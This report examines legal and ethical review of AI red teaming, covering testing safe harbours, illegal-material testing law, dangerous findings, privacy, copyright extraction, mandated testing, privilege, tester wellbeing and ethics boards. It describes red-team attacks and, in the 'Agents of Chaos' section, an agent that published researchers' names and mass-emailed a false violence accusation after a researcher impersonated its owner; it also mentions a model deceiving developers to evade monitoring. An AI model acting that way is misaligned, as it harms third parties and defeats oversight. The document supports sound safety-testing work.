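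An approver needs to know that a company can promise not to sue, but it can't promise that a prosecutor will not bring charges or that another company will not object. Companies also choose whether to offer this protection. OpenAI extended its protection to some academic safety research after reading an early draft of the proposal, and in January HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that other organisations can adopt. Legislators have been slower, and *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of ten US state bills on advanced AI.

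For their 2026 study of red-team instructions, Feffer and colleagues attacked only models they had permission to test. They had authorised access to one company's commercial models and asked several other organisations for permission to test theirs. None replied, which is partly why the main experiment used only open-weight models whose licences allowed such attacks. The main practical argument for giving researchers standing permission is that criminals would attack these systems without asking.

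### Material that is illegal to create or keep

Permission from a product's owner isn't enough if the test could produce something that is a crime to create or possess. For example, a company may want to know whether its image generator can produce child sexual abuse imagery, but in many countries a successful test would be a serious offence. Good intentions may not be a defence, and deleting the image afterwards doesn't undo its creation.

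The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) confirms that UK law prohibits creating, possessing or distributing these images, including AI-generated ones. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) accepted that the law either prevented companies from testing whether their models could produce such images or exposed companies that did so to significant legal risk. Developers could not find out when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked.

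Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to solve this by letting ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The defence can also cover tests involving extreme pornography, intimate images of adults made without their consent, and several other kinds of prohibited material. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers could authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images.

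The section came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects a tester only once ministers have made regulations, with Parliament's approval, and then authorised that tester. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees and create fines for testers who break the rules. A lawyer who read only that the UK now has a "testing defence" could give a company advice that puts it at legal risk.

The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting or possessing a tool for generating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. It had not come into force as of August 2026. The definition of a tool includes programs and "information in electronic form", so an engineer who fine-tuned a model to test whether it could produce such images might commit the offence without generating any. The government says the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse, not AI developers.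 The Act provides a defence for acts done to prevent crime, but the engineer would have to prove that it applied.

*How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reported that United States federal law gave testers no specific protection. Arkansas had made an exception for adversarial testing, but a state exception does not protect anyone from federal charges. Only the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had federal authorisation to handle abuse imagery. Thorn, a nonprofit that develops child-protection technology, had to wait for authorised partners to tell its engineers how its models were performing, and it did less red teaming than it wanted because it was unsure what the law allowed.

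Testers can look for indirect signs instead. Thorn suggests that a model that can produce both children and nude adults can probably combine the two. But removing one of these from the training data may not make a model safe. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, described preliminary results from a model whose developers had filtered out about 94% of the training images of one kind, such as images of children. The model could still produce a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses. So indirect tests can reveal a danger, but they can't show that a company has removed it.

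Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour for this testing. Some people fear that offenders would pose as testers, so she suggests protecting only a company's employees and contractors. A Justice Department letter or an executive order might be quicker, but a later administration could withdraw either. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* recommends that states adopt a good-faith safe harbour and clearer laws on attempts to create abuse images. Such laws would also matter to testers, because a prompt could be a criminal attempt even if the model refused it.

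In the EU, a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, began to apply on 2 December 2026. The ban also covers AI-generated child abuse material, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This gives developers another reason to check what their products can generate. Whether they may generate such images to test this depends on each member state's criminal law on creating and possessing them, so a team working in several countries needs an answer for each.

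An approver may therefore have to change the design of a test as well as its wording. For example, if counsel confirms that the request itself is lawful, the team could disconnect the image generator and check whether a filter blocks the request. The team also needs instructions for accidents, since a tester looking for something else may receive an illegal image. Testers normally report a failure by emailing a screenshot to a colleague, but doing that with an illegal image could create further copies and further offences.

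### Findings that are dangerous to share

Some results are legal to seek but risky to keep or share. Feffer and colleagues ran simulations that produced actionable instructions for making ricin, a poison. They published only shortened extracts, kept the full set of attacks and responses private, and offered it on request to researchers and to safety teams at the affected developers. A company cannot safely leave decisions about keeping and sharing such results to whichever tester obtains them.

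The law may also restrict who can see a red team's results. US export rules can treat showing controlled technical information to a foreign colleague as an export, even if both people are in the same US office. The company may need a licence unless the information is already public. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about nuclear weapon design unless the government has declassified it, and the government has long held that this includes designs private individuals work out themselves. A red team that asks a model for such a design might therefore be unable to judge the answer lawfully without government help.

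In the UK, under the Terrorism Act 2000, anyone who collects or possesses information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism commits an offence unless they have a reasonable excuse. The Act names journalism and academic research as examples of reasonable excuses. A commercial red team might well have one, but its lawyer would want a written record of the test's purpose before anyone asked a model how to make a bomb.

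By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times, as quoted by the news site Digg, reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

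The usual practice of telling the owner and publishing after 90 days works poorly for a weakness like this, because thousands of organisations may use the same encryption method and replacing it could take years. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December 2026 for careful disclosure but against slowing research, since other countries and laboratories could make the same discoveries. Lawyers can't settle that dispute, but before a test they can find out which government agencies the company must or may contact, whether an agency is making a request or giving an order, and who in the company can see the findings in the meantime.

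### Personal data and copyright

Testing the hospital's assistant on real patient records would be realistic, but patients may not expect their records to be used this way. In the EU, the GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data and sets stricter conditions for health data. In the United States, a hospital normally needs a special contract before an outside company can handle identifiable records on its behalf. Using invented records avoids most of these problems, and Google's testers similarly attack synthetic accounts instead of real ones. But testers using invented records can miss failures that occur only in long, untidy ones, so a hospital may have good reason to use a few real records under tight controls.

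A lawyer also needs to know quickly if the test exposes a real leak. Under the GDPR, an organisation must report a personal data breach to the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If testers discover that outsiders could have read patients' records for months, the hospital can't wait for the final report, so the team should know whom to call, even at the weekend.

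Effoduh noticed that extracted training data can raise the same legal questions as a stolen record. But a lawyer can't say what duties follow until engineers have confirmed that the text is genuine.

Copyright testing also needs both legal and technical judgement. In November 2024, the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, an academic medical centre in Boston, tested an internal assistant built on OpenAI's models. Wen and colleagues (2025) describe the exercise, which focused on copyright, in *Red Teaming for Generative AI*. The institute used the models through Microsoft, which promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims if they take specified precautions. The institute therefore ran the test partly for contractual reasons, and someone had to read the contract to know that the test was needed.

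The 42 participants came from universities, companies and government. They formed four teams, each of which tried to extract one kind of text.

| What the team tried to extract | Result |
|---|---|
| Books | Word-for-word dedications and nearly exact passages |
| News articles | No articles, even with jailbreaks |
| Scientific papers | Only general summaries |
| Clinical notes with restricted access | No failure of the privacy safeguards |

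The institute then added standing instructions on copyright to the assistant, which it put into use in January 2025. The exercise shows that an organisation that rents its model can still find and reduce a legal risk. Another team with more time might have got the assistant to reproduce a news article, so the exercise doesn't rule that out. Even a nearly exact passage isn't automatically infringement. Eichen and colleagues point out that lawyers can judge whether an output is similar enough to a protected work to create a legal problem, but someone must first measure the similarity properly, as the dispute over counting five-word matches showed.

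### Laws that require testing

The law sometimes requires tests rather than restricting them. A lawyer then has to determine which tests the company must run, who is qualified to run them and what the company has to publish. These duties fall mostly on the developers of the most powerful models, so a hospital or library that rents a chatbot will seldom face them directly.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties began in August 2025. An amendment postponed separate testing duties for high-risk systems, such as some tools used in medicine or hiring, until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

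Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. It bears directly on who should be on the team. Evaluation teams must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. The code gives three examples of suitable qualifications:

- A doctorate, recognised publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk.
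- Having developed a published, peer-reviewed or widely used method of evaluating that risk.
- Three years' work in a directly relevant field.

For most serious risks, developers that follow the code must also involve qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable. The code doesn't require a lawyer on the team, or a security expert for every risk, though a security expert would usually be the relevant subject expert for assessing a model's ability to help hackers. A company that tested its models using only machine learning engineers could struggle to show that it knew enough biology to assess help with biological weapons.

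California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, takes a lighter approach. Its fullest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results when they release a model, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to hire any particular kind of tester.

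California also requires developers to report certain serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Some behaviour that would count as an incident in ordinary use doesn't count in a test. For example, a developer may have to report that a model deceived it to get around monitoring, but not if the deception happened during an evaluation designed to provoke it. The red team's plan could therefore become evidence of whether the company had to file a report.

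New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. For a company covered by both states' laws and the EU's, one discovery could trigger several reporting deadlines with different definitions. A lawyer can prepare for this before the test by agreeing with the team on who will decide whether a failure is a reportable incident and what information that person will need.

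### Records and who may see them

A plaintiff could use a red team's records to show that a company knew about a flaw. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice, and lawyers sometimes try to extend it to a red team's tests and results. Eichen and colleagues found no court that had ruled directly on AI red teaming, so their advice relies on cases about other investigations.

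Most courts look at a document's main purpose to decide whether it is privileged. A test that a lawyer orders to find out whether a hiring tool breaks antidiscrimination law has a fairly good chance of protection. A routine test of whether a chatbot gives accurate answers doesn't become privileged because a lawyer attends the meeting or receives a copy of the report.

After a data breach, the retailer Target ran two investigations, one for business purposes and one for its outside lawyers. A court accepted that the lawyers' investigation was privileged because Target had kept the two apart. Eichen and colleagues suggest that companies split red teaming the same way, ideally with different testers for each part. Outside lawyers should hire any specialists for the legal part and record how they relied on the findings.

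This could protect a company's right to take frank legal advice, but it could also make the product less safe. A document can lose privilege if too many people see it, so Eichen and colleagues advise sharing findings only with employees who need them and telling the public and regulators as little as possible. An engineer working on another product with the same flaw might never hear about it. The separate business team might spend weeks finding a problem that the legal team already knows about.

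Privilege can cover a report but not the facts in it. If the red team reports that the hospital's assistant reveals patients' records, a patient's lawyer can still ask employees under oath whether it does. They would have to answer even if they knew it only from the report. If the company discloses part of a privileged report, it may also have to disclose the rest, especially if it releases the good results and holds back the bad ones.

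Laws that require testing make it even harder to keep that testing under legal privilege. A developer that publishes a summary of its risk assessments in California may struggle to argue that the underlying work was confidential legal advice, and a court could regard a test required before every release as ordinary business. California lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must generally explain what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The sounder approach is to treat safety testing as ordinary company work whose results engineers can use, and reserve privilege for the lawyers' own analysis of those results.

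Regulators may ask for the records too. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The Commission reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the Commission also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives and had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

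The Commission is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, so a company can receive such a demand even if no AI-specific law covers it. If the company has told customers that its product protects their data, the Commission may compare that promise with what the company's own testers found. Deleting findings once an investigation has begun would make the company's legal position much worse and could be a crime. Before testing starts, the lawyer and the team should therefore agree on how long the team will keep its records, and the lawyer must be able to stop routine deletion as soon as a dispute looks likely.

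### What counsel must answer, and when

| Trigger | Question for counsel | When the team needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's system | Who owns each part, and has each owner given permission that covers this attack? | Before the team maps or attacks the system |
| Material that may be illegal | Could the test create, request or store it, and does a legal defence cover these particular testers? | Before anyone writes a prompt, and at once if such material appears unexpectedly |
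| Weapons-related, classified or similarly sensitive findings | Who may see the result, in which countries, and which authority must or may the company tell? | Before the test, and again before anyone shares a finding |
| Personal data | May the team use these records, and would a leak start a reporting deadline? | Before anyone loads the data, and within hours of finding a leak |
| Copyright | Does a contract require this test, and could the output infringe someone's rights? | When planning the test, and when judging the extracted text |
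| A duty to test | Which tests does the law require, who is qualified to run them, and what must the company publish or report? | Before choosing the team, and again before release or after a serious incident |
| Records that others may demand | Which documents are privileged, who needs the findings, and how long must the company keep them? | Before the first document, and as soon as a lawsuit or investigation looks likely |

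## When ethics review becomes necessary

An ethicist on a red team looks for harm in the system, while an ethics reviewer decides whether the test itself treats participants, testers and third parties acceptably. With the hospital's patient-record assistant, an ethicist might notice that summaries repeat an insulting phrase from an old note. An ethics reviewer would ask whether patients would object to the team reading their notes, and whether anyone had warned the testers that some notes describe abuse. As with lawyers, one person can do both jobs, but preferably not for the same test.

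A lawyer's approval doesn't settle these questions. In many countries, it is probably legal to ask an employee to spend a month coaxing descriptions of torture out of a chatbot. In the United States, federal rules on research with human subjects mainly cover studies that the government funds or that support an application for a medical product. A software company that pays for its own tests may therefore have no legal duty to consult a review board, even if the tests could hurt someone.

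Most red-team tests don't need a board. An engineer who feeds invented records to a chatbot and reads the summaries puts nobody at risk.

### People as subjects

A red team may want to know whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It can ask a biologist to read the model's answers, but even correct answers may be useless to someone with no laboratory experience. Giving amateurs the model and observing what they can do in a laboratory is a more direct test, but it makes them subjects of an experiment.

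*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included growing human cells and assembling DNA. Participants received safety training but no instruction in how to do the tasks.

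Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though that difference could be due to chance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that the success rate with AI was about 1.4 times the rate without it, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

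So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and calculated afterwards that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models tested are also well over a year old, so the result is a poor guide to what current models would do.

Other teams could copy most of the safeguards. Participants gave written consent, received hourly pay, and could leave without losing what they had earned. The researchers chose a harmless strain of bacteria, a virus that doesn't cause disease, and cells that had tested negative for human pathogens, so even a participant who succeeded at every task would not have made anything dangerous. Advarra, an outside review board, approved the plan and every later amendment, including one on the second day that relaxed a requirement because too few participants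 could pipette accurately enough to move on.

A reviewer might still have questioned the bonus for completing the study. It encourages people to keep attending, which was necessary for the statistics, but it can also keep someone in a study they would rather leave.

An outside board should review the plan for a trial like this before anyone recruits participants, and again whenever the plan changes. The board needs the power to refuse, alter or suspend the study. A laboratory also needs a biosafety committee to check the materials, as this one had.

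The need for ethics review is less clear when people only rate a model's answers. Two papers from October 2026 answered the ethics approval question on the checklist for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. For *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a departmental committee at Ben-Gurion University approved a study that paid people £9 an hour to score AI advice on fictional problems. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) answered "No", on the grounds that its experts were only rating proposed molecules and the study carried no risk. That answer is probably right, but the people who wanted the study made the judgement themselves. For work like this, a one-page form sent to somebody outside the project would be enough.

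### What testers have to read and write

Unlike content moderators, who read what other people have posted, red teamers often have to help create harmful material, perhaps by posing as a trafficker or a white supremacist. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that this makes protecting testers' mental health a matter of workplace safety, as protective clothing is for firefighters.

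Pendse and colleagues collected no new data on testers and rely mainly on research into other jobs and situations. In one experiment they cite, volunteers gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. The volunteers showed physical signs of stress although they knew that the learner wasn't real, and some stress remained when they could communicate with her only through text. Pendse and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which red teamers reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, and felt worse about themselves the better they were at the work.

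Nobody knows how common this is. Gillespie and colleagues found little research on the psychological effects of red teaming, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes a similar gap. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 said they felt positive about their tasks when the company asked about their well-being. But they had chosen their own topics, so their answers may not apply to an employee whose manager assigns them a topic like child abuse or terrorism for months.

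Companies offer testers some support. OpenAI's published approach mentions mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent, and Bullwinkel and colleagues want testers to be able to disengage when they need to. Other organisers have used content warnings, breaks and mood checks, or let people choose topics they can tolerate.

Gillespie and colleagues point out that testers may avoid a company therapist because they fear for their jobs or have targets to meet. They also doubt organisers' claims that an event was safe because nobody visited the therapists on call. Mood checks can turn into surveillance, and a company may not want a record showing that its work made people ill.

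Research on content moderators suggests that talking to colleagues may matter more than counselling. Moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, as were those whose employers made mental health services available, but using the services was not significantly linked to lower distress. The people who seek counselling may be the most distressed, so this doesn't show that counselling fails. Pendse and colleagues recommend paid peer supporters, confidential care that is clearly separate from the employer, and varied projects. They also suggest borrowing from actors, who have routines for stepping out of a role. A tester might use a separate computer profile for attacks and log out of it before discussing how the session felt. These proposals are sensible but still need testing on red teamers.

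Crowdworkers usually have none of this support, so the warning they see before accepting a task matters more. For *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), Qian, Suh and colleagues held separate design sessions with 15 designers of such tasks, 11 workers and three representatives of crowdwork platforms. Workers wanted clear, specific warnings, but some task designers feared that details would put people off. The platform representatives wanted to protect workers without intervening much or reducing participation.

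The sessions explored what people wanted but did not test whether warnings reduce distress. On social media, some warnings seem to make people more anxious before they see the content. *Locating Risk* (2025), an earlier paper on the same kind of work, found that nobody is clearly responsible for telling crowdworkers about the risks, so whoever writes the task often has to use their own judgement.

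An ethics reviewer could take on that job. The reviewer should be outside the testers' line of management, read the task before recruitment starts, and check on testers during long projects. The reviewer should also be able to insist on a specific warning, limit the hours, and let testers decline a topic without losing pay or standing.

Ethics reviewers should also be able to block a bad solution. One tester whom Ren and colleagues interviewed described a team, at first mostly male, that checked AI systems for pornographic output. Some of the men were uncomfortable, and a manager said the work could affect their health. Managers gradually gave all of it to women. That reduced complaints from men but left women to do work that the manager considered harmful.

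### Playing someone in distress

Microsoft's testers posed as users who were grieving or thinking of self-harm to see how a chatbot would respond. This kept people in real distress away from a chatbot that might have given them a dangerous reply. However, a healthy tester may not write as a desperate person would, and a few conversations can't reproduce months of relying on a chatbot for company.

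Microsoft's guidelines for these conversations, which were still unfinished in January 2025, should make the acting more realistic because they give testers the background they need for each scenario. They are meant mainly for recognising risky replies, not for deciding whether a particular person should play the role.

Someone who has recently lost a parent might play a bereaved user most convincingly and also suffer the most from it. Pendse and colleagues cite reports of actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees and then developed similar symptoms themselves.

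A clinician should read the scenarios before testing begins, and testers should be able to turn one down without explaining why. The plan also needs to cover what happens if a tester stops acting and starts describing real problems. Anyone present should be able to end the session immediately, even if that spoils the data.

A team might want to copy real users' conversations to make its scenarios more accurate. Those users may have told the chatbot things they had told nobody else, and would hardly expect an employee to re-enact their conversations. A reviewer could require their consent, or have the team invent a person based on general clinical knowledge instead. If the company wants to recruit people who have experienced depression, those recruits become research subjects, and the study needs an outside board and a clinician on call.

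Refusing a test also carries risk, because if no tester tells the chatbot that they want to die, the first person to do so will be a customer. A reviewer who rejects a scenario should help the team find a safer way to answer the same question.

### Agents with real accounts

An AI agent with an email account can send a bad answer to other people, whereas a chatbot only shows it to the tester. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to manipulate a group of agents that could run programs, send email and remember past conversations.

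The study had several sensible safeguards. Each agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, away from anyone's personal files, and its owner could choose which accounts to share with it. The agents had their own email accounts and talked to people on private servers on Discord, a messaging service. To test whether an agent would leak private information, the researchers invented an owner named Daniel Varga, along with his bank account and life story.

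These measures protected the researchers' computers well, but the agents could still reach the outside world. One agent, Ash, posted on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents, about an experiment. Acquaintances outside the laboratory then told the researchers that somebody else's agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password. Ash also published researchers' names without their consent.

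In a further test after the two weeks, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner and claimed that a man called Haman Harasha was planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list and to others, and several people wrote back within minutes to ask about it. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the Wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther, so the accusation probably damaged no real person's reputation. Ash also tried to post it on Moltbook, but could not because its account was suspended for an unrelated reason.

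Not all recipients of that email had agreed to receive alarming messages, and a stranger might have called the police. An ethics reviewer could have asked the researchers to use a private copy of the social network and to have the software block email to any address not on an approved list. These restrictions would have made the study less realistic. The researchers wanted to see what happens when agents meet real people and other people's agents, and a private copy would not have produced the list of arrests.

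A reasonable compromise is to close every outside channel at first and open them one at a time. Someone who understands the agent's permissions should work with the ethics reviewer, who may not realise that an agent with a web browser can often post messages as well as read them. The two of them should review the plan before the agent receives any account and again after its first unexpected contact with an outsider. In this case, they could have withdrawn Ash's access to Moltbook after the first post and asked the researchers to write the accusation so that any recipient would recognise it as a test.

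### What to publish

Some of the details readers need to judge a red team's work can also help attackers. A test's instructions help readers interpret its results, but Feffer and colleagues found that some teams had withheld theirs to prevent misuse. Shapira and colleagues put the full logs of their Discord conversations online. That seems defensible for tricks that mostly amount to lying to an agent, which criminals hardly need a research paper to learn. Publishing a working method for getting a model to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious would be harder to defend.

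An ordinary review board may not be able to help with this. Under the US federal rules, its job is to protect participants, and it should not weigh the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Hong and colleagues therefore also had an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security. It advised on the design, considered the ethical risks of publishing, and authorised publication.

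Ethics reviewers need to know the field, because an outsider can't tell which details would save an attacker a lot of work. They can ask the authors to cut a passage, delay the paper until the developer has fixed the weakness, or share the full results only with vetted people. Legal restrictions on sensitive information may narrow these options.

Ethics review should start before the experiment does. A board that first sees the results at the end may be more willing to release reassuring results, such as a trial in which AI made no significant difference, than alarming ones. If this happened often, the published research would make AI look safer than it is. The team and the board can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance what they would publish after each possible outcome. Even when the method is too dangerous to share, they can usually report publicly that the test found a serious problem.

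### Independence, expertise and speed

An internal reviewer knows the product, can attend the planning meeting and may be able to answer questions the same day. But the company also pays the reviewer's salary, and a reviewer who keeps delaying a launch may lose the job. Gillespie and colleagues note that employees with social or cultural expertise may face conflicting incentives, and that confidentiality agreements can stop staff from raising concerns in public.

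Members of an outside board can refuse a test without risking their jobs. However, people who usually review drug trials may never have heard of prompt injection, and a board that meets once a month is too slow for a company that changes its model every week. An outside board isn't completely independent either, since commercial boards charge the organisations whose studies they review.

The trial by Hong and colleagues shows how to handle a lack of expertise by dividing the review. The outside review board dealt with the participants, a biosafety committee with the laboratory, and the advisory board with publication, so no group had to understand all three areas.

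It also shows how hard it is to keep interested parties out. Two of the ten advisers represented organisations that funded the trial. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the three companies that made the models. The funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI, so there was little opportunity to influence the findings. But the advisory board could decide whether to publish them. It would have been better for the funders' representatives to advise on the science but take no part in that decision.

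A company can speed up review by asking the outside board to approve types of test instead of each individual test. For example, the board might allow any conversation about bereavement, provided that a clinician has read the scenario and no tester does more than two hours a day. The internal reviewer then only has to check that each new test meets those terms. In an emergency, any tester or reviewer should be able to stop a test immediately. After a serious incident, only the outside board should be able to restart it, so that a manager in a hurry can't overrule the person who raised the alarm.

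A company can give internal reviewers more independence by having them report to its directors instead of the head of the product, and by guaranteeing in writing that they may take a dispute to the outside board. The company could still pick a board that rarely refuses anything. A hospital may already have a research ethics committee that knows its patients and has no stake in the software. Someone from the red team would need to explain to the committee what the assistant can do and whom it can contact.
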